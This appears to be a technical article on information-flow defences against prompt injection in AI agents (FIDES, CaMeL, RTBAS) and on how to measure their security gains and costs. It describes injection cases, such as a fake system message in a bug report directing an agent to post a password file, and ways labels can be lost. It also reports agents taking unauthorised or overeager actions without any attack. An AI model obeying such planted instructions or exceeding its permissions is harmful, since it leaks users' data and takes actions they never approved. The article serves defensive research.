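The agent can do a data-dependent task in several ways, all of which give the untrusted data some influence. The way that gives it the least influence restricts the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers. In the meeting example, the planning model has the quarantined model check whether the emails contain a meeting request and receives only "true" or "false". If the answer is "true", the planning model has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

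Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label and order types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, a choice from three options carries about 1.6 bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then block consequential calls that depend on untrusted free text but allow those that depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, because a single bit cannot hold a planted instruction.

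However, a small amount of information can have large consequences. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The yes-or-no answer determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation, so Zhou and Zhang argue that the system must also check whether the source is authorised to make that decision. An agent that asks many such questions also gives an attacker more control. If it asks 20 yes-or-no questions about an attacker's document, the attacker can choose among about a million combinations of answers. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them, so those tests provide no evidence about this weakness.

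The agent can instead inspect a variable, which puts its full text into the conversation. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, so the gate may block or hold later calls. This doesn't hinder the agent if it has no consequential calls left, for instance because it only needs to report an answer to the user.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that considers these drawbacks when planning. It sees the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. Once it has opened one variable without the user's endorsement, it opens all the others too, since the conversation is already untrusted and hiding them would no longer help.

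Endorsement means that the user decides to trust a piece of untrusted data. The software changes the data's label from U to T, and the agent can then read it without making the conversation untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls, and the agent then carries out all ten items on its own.

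This saving concentrates the risk in a single decision. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list and the user endorses the email without noticing, the trusted-action policy will not stop the resulting call. Approving calls one by one would give the user a separate chance to notice the item, though they may be paying less attention by the eleventh prompt. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people make these decisions correctly, so their experiments don't show how often users would endorse an email that contains an attack.

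They deliberately left out the equivalent for secrecy, in which the user would mark private data as free to share. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on who receives the data, so the user approves each disclosure separately.

### FIDES, CaMeL and RTBAS

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that handles label spread differently from FIDES. CaMeL commits to a plan before any untrusted data arrives. According to Willison, the privileged model converts the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it.

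In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and passes the address to the email-sending tool. The quarantined model must return text formatted as an email address, but an attacker who wrote the email could supply their own address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. According to TechSpot, it can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

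Because CaMeL's interpreter runs ordinary code, it can track each value separately instead of giving everything in a conversation the same label. An untrusted address then affects only the calls that use it. However, this design is less flexible. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what its tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can inspect a variable and change course, although doing so results in a stricter label.

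RTBAS (Zhong et al.) keeps a normal conversation, but before each step a component called a screener estimates which parts of it matter for that step. The software joins the labels of those parts and hides every part whose label is stricter than the joined label. The model then chooses its next call based on what remains. If the call violates the policy under the joined label, the user must confirm it.

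Suppose an RTBAS agent has read an outsider's email and the user then asks it to book a table. If the screener selects only the user's request, the software hides the email and the booking can run as a trusted action. In the basic design of Costa and colleagues, which hides nothing, the email would have made the rest of the session untrusted. FIDES would avoid this by storing the email's text in a variable, unless the agent opened that variable.

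Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and identifies the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network whose inputs are attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of a model's input affects its output. The network classified 81% of held-out test cases correctly. In a separate test on private data, the language model identified exactly the right categories of data for about 70% of calls, and the neural network did so for about 57%.

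Zhong and colleagues argue that these errors cannot compromise security. If the screener wrongly leaves out a malicious email, the software hides it from the model. If the screener wrongly includes it, the call carries the email's untrusted label and needs confirmation. The argument is sound as long as the labels are right, and it explains why RTBAS can use an unreliable estimate without becoming a probabilistic gate. The errors can still cause needless confirmations or leave the model without information it needs.

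Screening also uses more tokens (the units of text that models process) and takes more time. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, RTBAS used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and took an average of 9 to 10 seconds per task instead of 4.

| | FIDES | CaMeL | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planning model can read | Data that would not make the label stricter, and any variable it chooses to open | The user's request, but no raw untrusted content | The parts of the history that remain after screening |
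| What determines a call's label | The conversation and the variables passed to the call | The values that the program used | The parts that the screener selected |
| When untrusted data must affect the choice of call | The agent opens a variable, and the gate may block later calls | The plan cannot adapt | The user confirms the call |

### What the guarantee covers

All three systems can guarantee that certain calls never run without approval, which no classifier can. Costa and colleagues also prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that running a particular sequence of calls does not copy secrets into public places. Formally, if *g* is the effect of those calls, and two versions of the agent's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must agree on everything public.

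The property does not cover what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent orders a second audit only when a confidential report is bad, the order reveals something about the report. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover such inferences, but it would essentially forbid the agent from writing to any public place after reading something secret.

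The guarantee also requires correct labels, which developers have to supply. There are several ways to get them wrong:

- Microsoft and GitHub's prototype labels everything in a private repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private issue, any instructions planted in the report become trusted too.
- In one AgentDojo case, text that the user had supposedly written contained a possible injection. Zhong and colleagues had labelled the user's text as trusted, so RTBAS did not track it.
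- Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline for a benchmark, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face.
- Tools can lose labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that may send private messages and has a second tool that returns sent messages as public data. By sending a message to the user and reading it back, the agent would turn private data into public data.

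Policies can be wrong too. If a developer forgets that a tool for creating calendar events also emails the participants, a correct label won't prevent the disclosure. The researchers also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who hides instructions in a tool's description, which the planning model reads as trusted text.

Even with perfect labels and policies, the gate does not catch the model's own mistakes, such as sending the summary to the wrong colleague. Nor would it catch the misreadings of user consent behind many of the misses in Anthropic's tests, because an agent that force-pushes when told to "Clean up the PR" may have read nothing untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues therefore think information-flow control can replace human approval only where that approval is a defence against attacks.

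An evaluator should therefore report the miss rate of such a gate separately for attacks and for the model's own mistakes. The rate should be zero for attacks that the policy covers if the labels are correct, and a miss points to an error in the labels, the policy or the software. The rate could be close to 100% for overeager actions and honest mistakes.

### Deployment in 2026

By mid-2026, Microsoft had moved these ideas from research code into products, but only as optional or experimental features. It worked with GitHub to label the results from GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which gives agents access to repositories and issues. Developers have to enable the labels in the server's configuration. The server then labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted.

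Labels have no effect unless the agent's software uses them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for labels, which users turn on with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after each tool result and shows the user a dialogue when a call violates the policy. The first version enforces policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools and does not support other servers. The label rule therefore does not cover every tool call, and an evaluator who tested only the supported tools would overstate the protection.

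Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a fuller version of FIDES. Microsoft's documentation describes this version as experimental and available only for Python. By default, it hides untrusted results in variables and blocks calls that violate a policy. Developers can set it to prompt the user instead of blocking the call, or to track labels without blocking anything so they can see what it would have blocked.

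The documentation describes an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a public report containing a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. With hiding switched off, the model may obey, and the gate permits it to read the file. But the file is private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the gate blocks the comment whether or not the model recognised the attack.

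Tools that a developer has not labelled are treated as untrusted and public by default. This default fails closed for trust but not for secrecy, although Microsoft describes it simply as failing closed. "Public" is the least restrictive secrecy label, so if a developer forgot to label the tool that reads the password file, the file's contents would count as public under the rule on comments. Developers who care about secrecy need to label every tool that can return private data, or choose a stricter default.

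Untrusted labels also spread in this framework, as they do in the basic design. With hiding switched off, one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or that loosen when the software shortens the conversation history. Loosening them then would need care, because a summary of an untrusted report can still contain the attacker's instructions.

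Most other tools do not supply labels. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them, placed between an agent and ordinary Model Context Protocol servers. For each tool, a developer has to define the structure of its results, write a function that assigns their labels, and write or choose a policy. This is manageable for an agent with 10 tools but a lot of work for a company with several hundred, and each function can introduce the labelling errors described above. Microsoft plans to propose standard support for labels to the protocol's community, which would let a server's author do this work once for all its users.

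## Measuring the security gain against attacks

How much harm a gate prevents depends on both its miss rate and how often the agent attempts something harmful. Suppose an agent requests the attacker's call in a share *a* of attack attempts, and the gate lets a share *m* of those calls run. Attacks then succeed at a rate of *a* without the gate and *am* with it, so the security gain is *a*(1 − *m*). A gate that misses 10% of these calls gives a gain of 72 percentage points for an agent that obeys 80% of attacks, but only 0.9 points for an agent that obeys 1%.

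An evaluator can measure the gain in five steps:

1. Collect attacks that nobody used to design or tune the gate, as Apollo Research did when it retested auto mode.
2. Run the agent on these attacks without the gate.
3. Run it again with the gate switched on, keeping the model, prompts, tools and settings the same.
4. Judge both sets of runs by the same rule, which must not depend on the gate's decisions.
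5. Report both success rates, the number of different attacks and the number of runs of each, along with how much of the user's work the agent completed under attack.

### Choosing a baseline and a judge

The two sets of runs have to match because attack success varies widely with the rest of the system. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, prompt injections worked in 25% of tasks on average across six models, and the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or context could double the rate. If two products differ in their models or interfaces as well as their gates, comparing them can't isolate either gate's effect.

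A matching baseline is hard to find in ordinary use. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent did harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request.

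The difference is large, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions would solve both problems.

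The judge can be a person, a model or a fixed program. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that compares the data before and after each run, for example to check whether money has reached the attacker's account. It avoids using a model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. A gate's own log cannot replace the judge, because it lists as acceptable every harmful call that the gate missed.

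### AgentDojo and WASP

AgentDojo pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same simulated environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that stops working whenever it encounters an injection would have an attack success rate of zero but low utility under attack.

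In AgentDojo's original tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents less than 25% of the time, and adding an injection detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. Debenedetti and colleagues made it easy to add new attacks because testing against a fixed set overstates the protection from defences that have no security guarantees.

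*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a web browser on working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker has an ordinary account on the site and can post an issue or a comment but can't alter the rest of the page. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, such as becoming an owner of the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account. It pairs each goal with two harmless requests from the user.

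WASP measures attack success at two points. The intermediate rate is the share of runs in which the injection diverts the agent from the user's task, and the end-to-end rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Evtimov and colleagues found that injections often diverted agents, but the agents were seldom capable enough to finish the attack. If an agent without a gate has a low end-to-end rate, that rate may therefore rise when its developer switches to a more capable model.

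A gate on consequential calls may not change how often injections divert the agent, since the agent can still read an injection and start to follow it. An evaluator who measured only diversion could conclude that the gate was useless even if it stopped every attack before any harm occurred.

### FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested their information-flow policies on three agents built on GPT-4o. The basic agent reads all tool results directly. The variables-only agent never sees untrusted results, and FIDES hides them but can open them when needed. The attacker knows which tools the agent has. Costa and colleagues give the number of successful injections according to AgentDojo's program and after their own review:

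| Agent | No policy checks: AgentDojo | No policy checks: after review | Policy checks: AgentDojo | Policy checks: after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160 | 152 | 20 | 0 |
| Variables only | 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| FIDES | 23 | 21 | 3 | 0 |

The policy checks prevented 152 successful attacks on the basic agent but only 21 on FIDES, because hiding untrusted data had already stopped most of the others. Comparing FIDES with checks to the basic agent without them would attribute the effect of both changes to the checks.

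Costa and colleagues write that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected basic agent, but this doesn't fit their description of the test. They pair every user task with every attacker goal in its environment. The original version of AgentDojo has 629 such pairs, and their version has more attacker goals, so the 152 successes would be less than a quarter of the attacks.

The zeros also depend on who judges whether an attack succeeded. Costa and colleagues overruled AgentDojo's program in three kinds of cases. In the first, the program counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the call. In the second, the policy permitted the action, such as posting a message without links to a Slack channel whose members could already read everything in the message. The third kind was text-to-text attacks, which change what the agent writes without changing its calls or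 leaking private data.

Only the first reason describes a clear error by the program. A user whose agent posts an attacker's message to colleagues might well call that a successful attack. It is more accurate to say that no attack violated the policies, which is what a correct implementation should achieve. This result confirms that the software works, but how much protection it provides depends on the policies chosen.

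The cost depends on the baseline too. Averaged over the four environments, the agents completed the following shares of tasks when there was no attack:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |

When both agents run with security checks, FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, which is the widely quoted 8% improvement. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, the advantage is 16 points. Without checks, hiding and retrieving data lowers FIDES's task completion by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or failed to use them. Replacing an unprotected GPT-4o agent with FIDES would lower task completion by about 34 points.

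Attacks also disrupted FIDES's work less than the basic agent's, a difference that an attack success rate of zero would not show. On Slack tasks with policy checks, the basic agent's completion rate fell from 20.0% without an attack to 9.5% under attack, while FIDES's fell from 47.6% to 41.9%.

CaMeL, which commits to a plan before reading untrusted data, has similar results. According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the research, it solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks fell from 300 to 0. Some attacks still succeeded in a few combinations of model and environment, but these were text-to-text attacks, which CaMeL isn't designed to stop. For example, a planted review could make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and a user who booked it might still lose money.

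CaMeL's smaller loss (7 points, against 34 for FIDES) doesn't show that it is the better design, because the tests used different models, which differ in how well they can work without seeing the data.

### What the model attempts and what the gate admits

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, recorded separately whether the model requested the attacker's call and whether the attacker's goal was carried out. Their environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including ones for sending email, running shell commands and changing the settings of industrial equipment. They ran 156 attack episodes per defence on each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

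Some defences try to influence the model, for example by adding a warning to the prompt, or by marking untrusted text and also using a detector. Others are gates that apply fixed rules. The strictest gate, a task-bound monitor, permits only what the user's task requires and restricts where confidential data can go.

| Defence | 1.5B model: requested | 1.5B model: carried out | 7B model: requested | 7B model: carried out |
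|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Marked text and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

With the monitor in place, both models still requested the attacker's call about as often as with no defence, so nearly all of the gain came from the gate. The warning worked only by changing what the model attempted. It made no detectable difference to the smaller model but lowered the larger one's rate by 31 points, so its value would have to be measured again for every new model.

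Every attack that got past the monitor, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, came from the same task, so the sixfold difference doesn't show that the monitor is generally worse with the larger model. In that task, the user asks for a report on equipment pressure, and the attacker wants the report to contain a false statement. The monitor lets the agent write the report because the user requested one, and it doesn't check the report's content.

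If the 156 episodes were divided evenly among the 13 tasks, each task had 12, so the attack on the report worked every time with the larger model. The 7.7% would then come entirely from that one task. A company's own rate could be anywhere from zero to much higher than 7.7%, depending on how often its agents write reports. A list of the attacks that a gate can't stop is therefore more useful than the average.

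Tests with fixed attacks can also miss differences between gates. With the larger model, naive argument checks let through 21% of attacks and hardened checks 22%. Aljumaily and colleagues then tested the gates directly on 33 variants of harmful calls, using tricks such as adding the attacker to a list of recipients. The naive checks would have admitted 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The models had rarely exposed the naive checks' weakness because they did not vary their arguments to get past the checks.

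Another way to test a gate on its own is to replace the model with a program that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant. In this simulation, attacks succeeded in 92% of episodes with the list of allowed tools and 23% with the task-bound monitor. Aljumaily and colleagues also rated the severity of the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10, and the average was 7.08 for the list and 0.69 for the monitor, which let no severe action through. The severity scale is their own, but the comparison shows that the attacks still possible under the monitor were much less harmful.

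The judge in this study is a program that does not use the gate's output. Two of the researchers checked its labels by hand on 200 episodes, and each agreed with it on at least 96%. However, the judge and the monitor use the same list of authorised actions. If the list wrongly included a harmful action, the monitor would allow it and the judge would count the run as safe. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate is partly due to this design. The judge also detects a false report only if it contains the attacker's exact phrase, so it misses paraphrases.

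The evaluation separated attacks from the models' own mistakes. Without a gate, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of episodes that contained no attack. Blaming every unauthorised action on the attacker would have overstated both the attack success rate and the gain from the gate.

### The Trajectory Labs trial

Even a good gate can prevent few attacks if the model rarely obeys attackers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with 10 runs of each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic didn't have access to the scenarios. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not in the results.

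| Product and model | Without the gate | With the gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points |

The Claude Code results cover Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If each model faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate without auto mode corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had about two successful attacks to prevent. If auto mode had no effect and there were equal numbers of runs with and without it, two randomly distributed successes would both occur in the runs without it a quarter of the time. The trial is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but almost no evidence that auto mode adds protection against them.

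Codex's gate, Auto-review, reduced successful attacks by about 69%, but Codex users would still have faced more of them than Claude Code users with no gate. Someone choosing between the complete products should compare their final rates, 0% for Claude Code and 5.83% for Codex. A developer choosing a gate for their own model needs to know what share of attempted attacks each gate stops, which requires testing both gates on the same model. That model should obey the attacks often enough for the gates' effect to be measurable.

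The product comparison also has limits. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through the same custom software, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, so Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

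### Why 0 of 720 is weaker than it looks

If an attack fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 720 independent attempts, the limit is 0.42%. But each Claude model faced only 72 scenarios, ten times each. The ten runs of a scenario share the same task, tools and planted text, so a model that resists once will probably resist again. If all ten runs always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be 4.1%.

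Suppose 2% of possible scenarios contain an attack that always works. A random sample of 72 scenarios would have a 23% chance of including none of them, and repeating each scenario ten times wouldn't change that. With 720 different scenarios, the chance would be less than one in a million.

The true limit is between 0.42% and 4.1%. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, 720 runs are equivalent to about 720 / (1 + 9*ρ*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 independent runs and a limit of 2.3%. Trajectory Labs can't estimate *ρ* from runs that all ended the same way, but it could from Codex's 42 successes with Auto-review. The correlation would be high if these came from only five scenarios and close to zero if they were spread over 42.

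If Aljumaily and colleagues' 156 episodes count as independent, the 95% interval for the task-bound monitor's 7.7% is 4% to 13%. For an attacker who picks the most effective type of attack, the researchers resampled whole tasks as well as repeated runs and got an interval of 0% to 23%.

An evaluator with a budget of 720 runs gets the tightest limit by running 720 different scenarios once each. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve, for example by counting the scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. In either case, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample. An attacker who optimised against the current models instead of Opus 4.7 could do better.

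### Whether labels follow the attacker's influence

A data-flow gate can stop an attack only if the untrusted label reaches the call that the attacker influenced. Testing this separately helps explain why a gate fails. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data influences a consequential call. In the rest, the agent may read untrusted data and make such a call, but the data doesn't influence the call.

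Their own tracker, NeuroTaint, uses the log after a run to reconstruct where each piece of text came from, including text that the agent stored in memory and retrieved in a later session. It then searches the call's arguments for the source's wording or meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source.

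Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES:

| Evidence of influence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a marker | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| The same or similar wording | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| The same meaning, including later reuse | 85 | 88% | 47% |
| Several scattered fragments | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Only the decision to make the call | 40 | 93% | 43% |

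NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms on the 200 scenarios without influence, and the baseline raised 106. The baseline flagged 54% of scenarios with influence and 53% of those without, so its alarms barely indicated whether influence was present. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines the share of real influences found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.928, and the baseline's was 0.522.

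The false alarms are to be expected, because the design of Costa and colleagues assumes that everything the model has read affects its next call. The missed influences are more surprising, because under that assumption a paraphrase or a changed choice of tool can't remove the label within a conversation. The baseline instead looked for known paths from tools that read untrusted data to tools that act. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which may mean that it wasn't properly connected to them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that FIDES itself would miss these attacks.

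An agent's long-term memory can lose the label that marks text as untrusted. If an agent saves an untrusted document on Monday and its memory tool returns the text without that label on Thursday, the gate will treat the attacker's words as trusted. An evaluator can test for this by planting text in one session and checking whether it is still labeled untrusted in the next.

NeuroTaint runs after the calls have taken effect, so it can't replace a gate. It also relies on similarity thresholds and a model's judgement. In ten of its 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or delayed reuse had weakened the resemblance to the source. It beat the baseline by a wide margin only on the benchmark its developers built. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, it and the baseline scored almost the same.

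The choice of model also affects this test. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint found 94% of the influences, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it found only 55%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model resisted some attacks before they could influence a call. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as containing an influence, so the tracker loses points for missing influences that may not have occurred. To test labels fairly, an evaluator has to score only the runs in which the attack influenced the agent.

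## Measuring the legitimate work that gets blocked

Even a small false-positive rate per call can lead to false blocks in most long tasks. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, an agent that makes 200 independent legitimate calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^200). The agent may recover by retrying the call in a form that the gate accepts, finding another route or asking the user for permission. If none of these works, the task fails.

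### From false blocks to failed tasks

Let *f* be the false-positive rate, *n* the number of calls in a run and *r* the share of false blocks from which the agent recovers. Of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the gate then causes a share 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*n* to fail. With a rate of 0.4% and 200 calls, the result ranges widely:

| False blocks from which the agent recovers | Runs that fail because of the gate |
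|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

Anthropic writes that after a block Claude "usually" finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If "usually" means 60% of the time, a quarter of these runs would still fail, but if it means 99%, hardly any would. Asking the user also helps only if someone is there to answer, so an agent that stops at midnight to ask about a harmless command may do nothing until morning.

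The calculation assumes that false blocks are independent, but they often come in bursts because an agent repeats the kind of call that the gate wrongly blocks. In 1,000 runs of 200 calls each, a false-block rate of 0.4% produces about 800 false blocks. These would affect about 550 runs if they were independent but at most 80 if they came in bursts of ten, although each affected run would then be more likely to fail.

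An evaluator can measure the loss directly by running the same legitimate tasks with and without the gate and comparing the completion rates. If the evaluator also records what the agent did after each false block, the developer can see whether to improve the gate or the agent's recovery. Completion rates don't measure the user's effort, though, since a task that needed 15 approvals counts the same as one that needed none.

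### HITL load and TCR@k

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that include this effort. HITL stands for "human in the loop", and TCR for "task completion rate". Let *τ*ᵢ be the agent's run on task *i*, and let *v*(*τ*ᵢ) be the number of calls in it that fail the gate's policy and therefore need a human. For *n* tasks:

- HITL load = the sum of *v*(*τ*ᵢ) over the tasks that the agent completes
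- TCR@*k* = (the number of tasks that the agent completes with *v*(*τ*ᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no human help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes if a human approves every call.

Suppose Nina asks her agent to pay the bill in a file and tell Omar, her manager, that it has done so. The agent makes three calls:

1. It reads the file. Reading needs no approval, but the conversation becomes untrusted.
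2. It requests the payment. The information-flow rule allows payments only from a trusted conversation, so Nina has to approve this one.
3. It sends Omar the message. Omar may read the file, so the rule lets the message go out.

This run has *v*(*τ*) = 1. If Nina had to approve every consequential call, it would have *v*(*τ*) = 2. Four more invented tasks complete the example:

| Task | Completed | Interventions if Nina approves everything | Interventions with the information-flow rule |
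|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill and tell Omar | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Summarise three emails for Nina | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Send Omar a project summary | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Do four errands from an email | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Rebook a hotel | No | 6 | 5 |

The HITL load is 7 if Nina approves everything and 5 with the rule. The rule also raises TCR@0 from 20% to 40% and TCR@1 from 40% to 60%, while TCR@∞ is 80% in both cases.

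The hotel task adds nothing to either load, even though it interrupted Nina five or six times. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because a user would probably refuse some of the calls and give up. In most of their failed runs, the agent made no progress and kept attempting calls that failed the policy. A real user would still see the first few of those prompts, so the HITL load understates the number of interruptions. An agent can also look better by failing difficult tasks, because those tasks drop out of the sum.

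The load is a total, so it also depends on how many tasks the test has. Dividing it by the number of completed tasks makes tests easier to compare.

*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses related measures. Its human intervention rate is the share of steps that humans contribute, and its rescue rate is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone but completes once a human takes part. It also scores whether requests for authorisation are well timed or concern trivial actions, which HITL load does not measure.

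### Comparing agents at the same level of help

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies of information-flow control made an unfair comparison. They measured the gated agent at TCR@0, where every call that fails the policy is blocked. The ungated agent was measured at what amounts to TCR@∞, because all of its calls run as if a human had approved them.

Their results with OpenAI's o3-mini show how much this matters. An agent with basic information-flow control, which hides no data from the model, completes 35.5% of tasks without help. The ungated agent completes 62.5%, so the gate appears to lower completion by 27 percentage points. But if the ungated agent has to ask before each consequential call and nobody answers, it completes only 24.3%, which is 11.2 points less than the agent with information-flow control. With unlimited help, both agents complete 62.5%.

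Comparing agents at equal levels of human help also separates tasks lost to blocks from tasks lost because the model uses the security software badly. With GPT-4o and no human help, FIDES completes 50.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the ungated agent. Unlimited human approvals raise FIDES only to 56.3%, so about 6 points of the 21.9-point gap come from running without approvals, and the other 16 remain even if a human approves everything. With o3-mini and unlimited approvals, FIDES completes 64.3% of tasks, slightly more than the ungated agent, so the whole apparent loss comes from running without approvals.

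Whether the original comparison is unfair depends on what the user would do otherwise. For someone who now approves every consequential call, the information-flow rule saves work. Someone who runs the agent with prompts switched off already gets the 62.5% without interruptions, so the fall to 35.5% is a real loss for them. It is also a loss for a user whose classifier rarely blocks legitimate calls. Kolluri and colleagues exclude classifiers from their tests because they offer no guarantee and attackers have bypassed many of them. That is a reason to value the rule's guarantee, but these users would still see the fall.

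### Prudentia on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test Prudentia, their policy-aware version of FIDES. They ran each agent five times on AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, using the same policies as the original FIDES tests. The average HITL loads were:

| Model | Approve everything | Basic information-flow control | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
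| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The agents completed the following shares of tasks without help, with the shares for unlimited help in brackets:

| Model | Approve everything | Basic information-flow control | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% (72.2%) | 38.4% (72.2%) | 50.3% (56.3%) | 42.5% (61.4%) |
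| o3-mini | 24.3% (62.5%) | 35.5% (62.5%) | 50.1% (64.3%) | 59.1% (69.8%) |
| o4-mini | 32.8% (70.1%) | 42.5% (70.1%) | 53.2% (75.7%) | 59.4% (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% (72.3%) | 43.4% (72.3%) | 57.1% (78.9%) | 72.7% (80.0%) |

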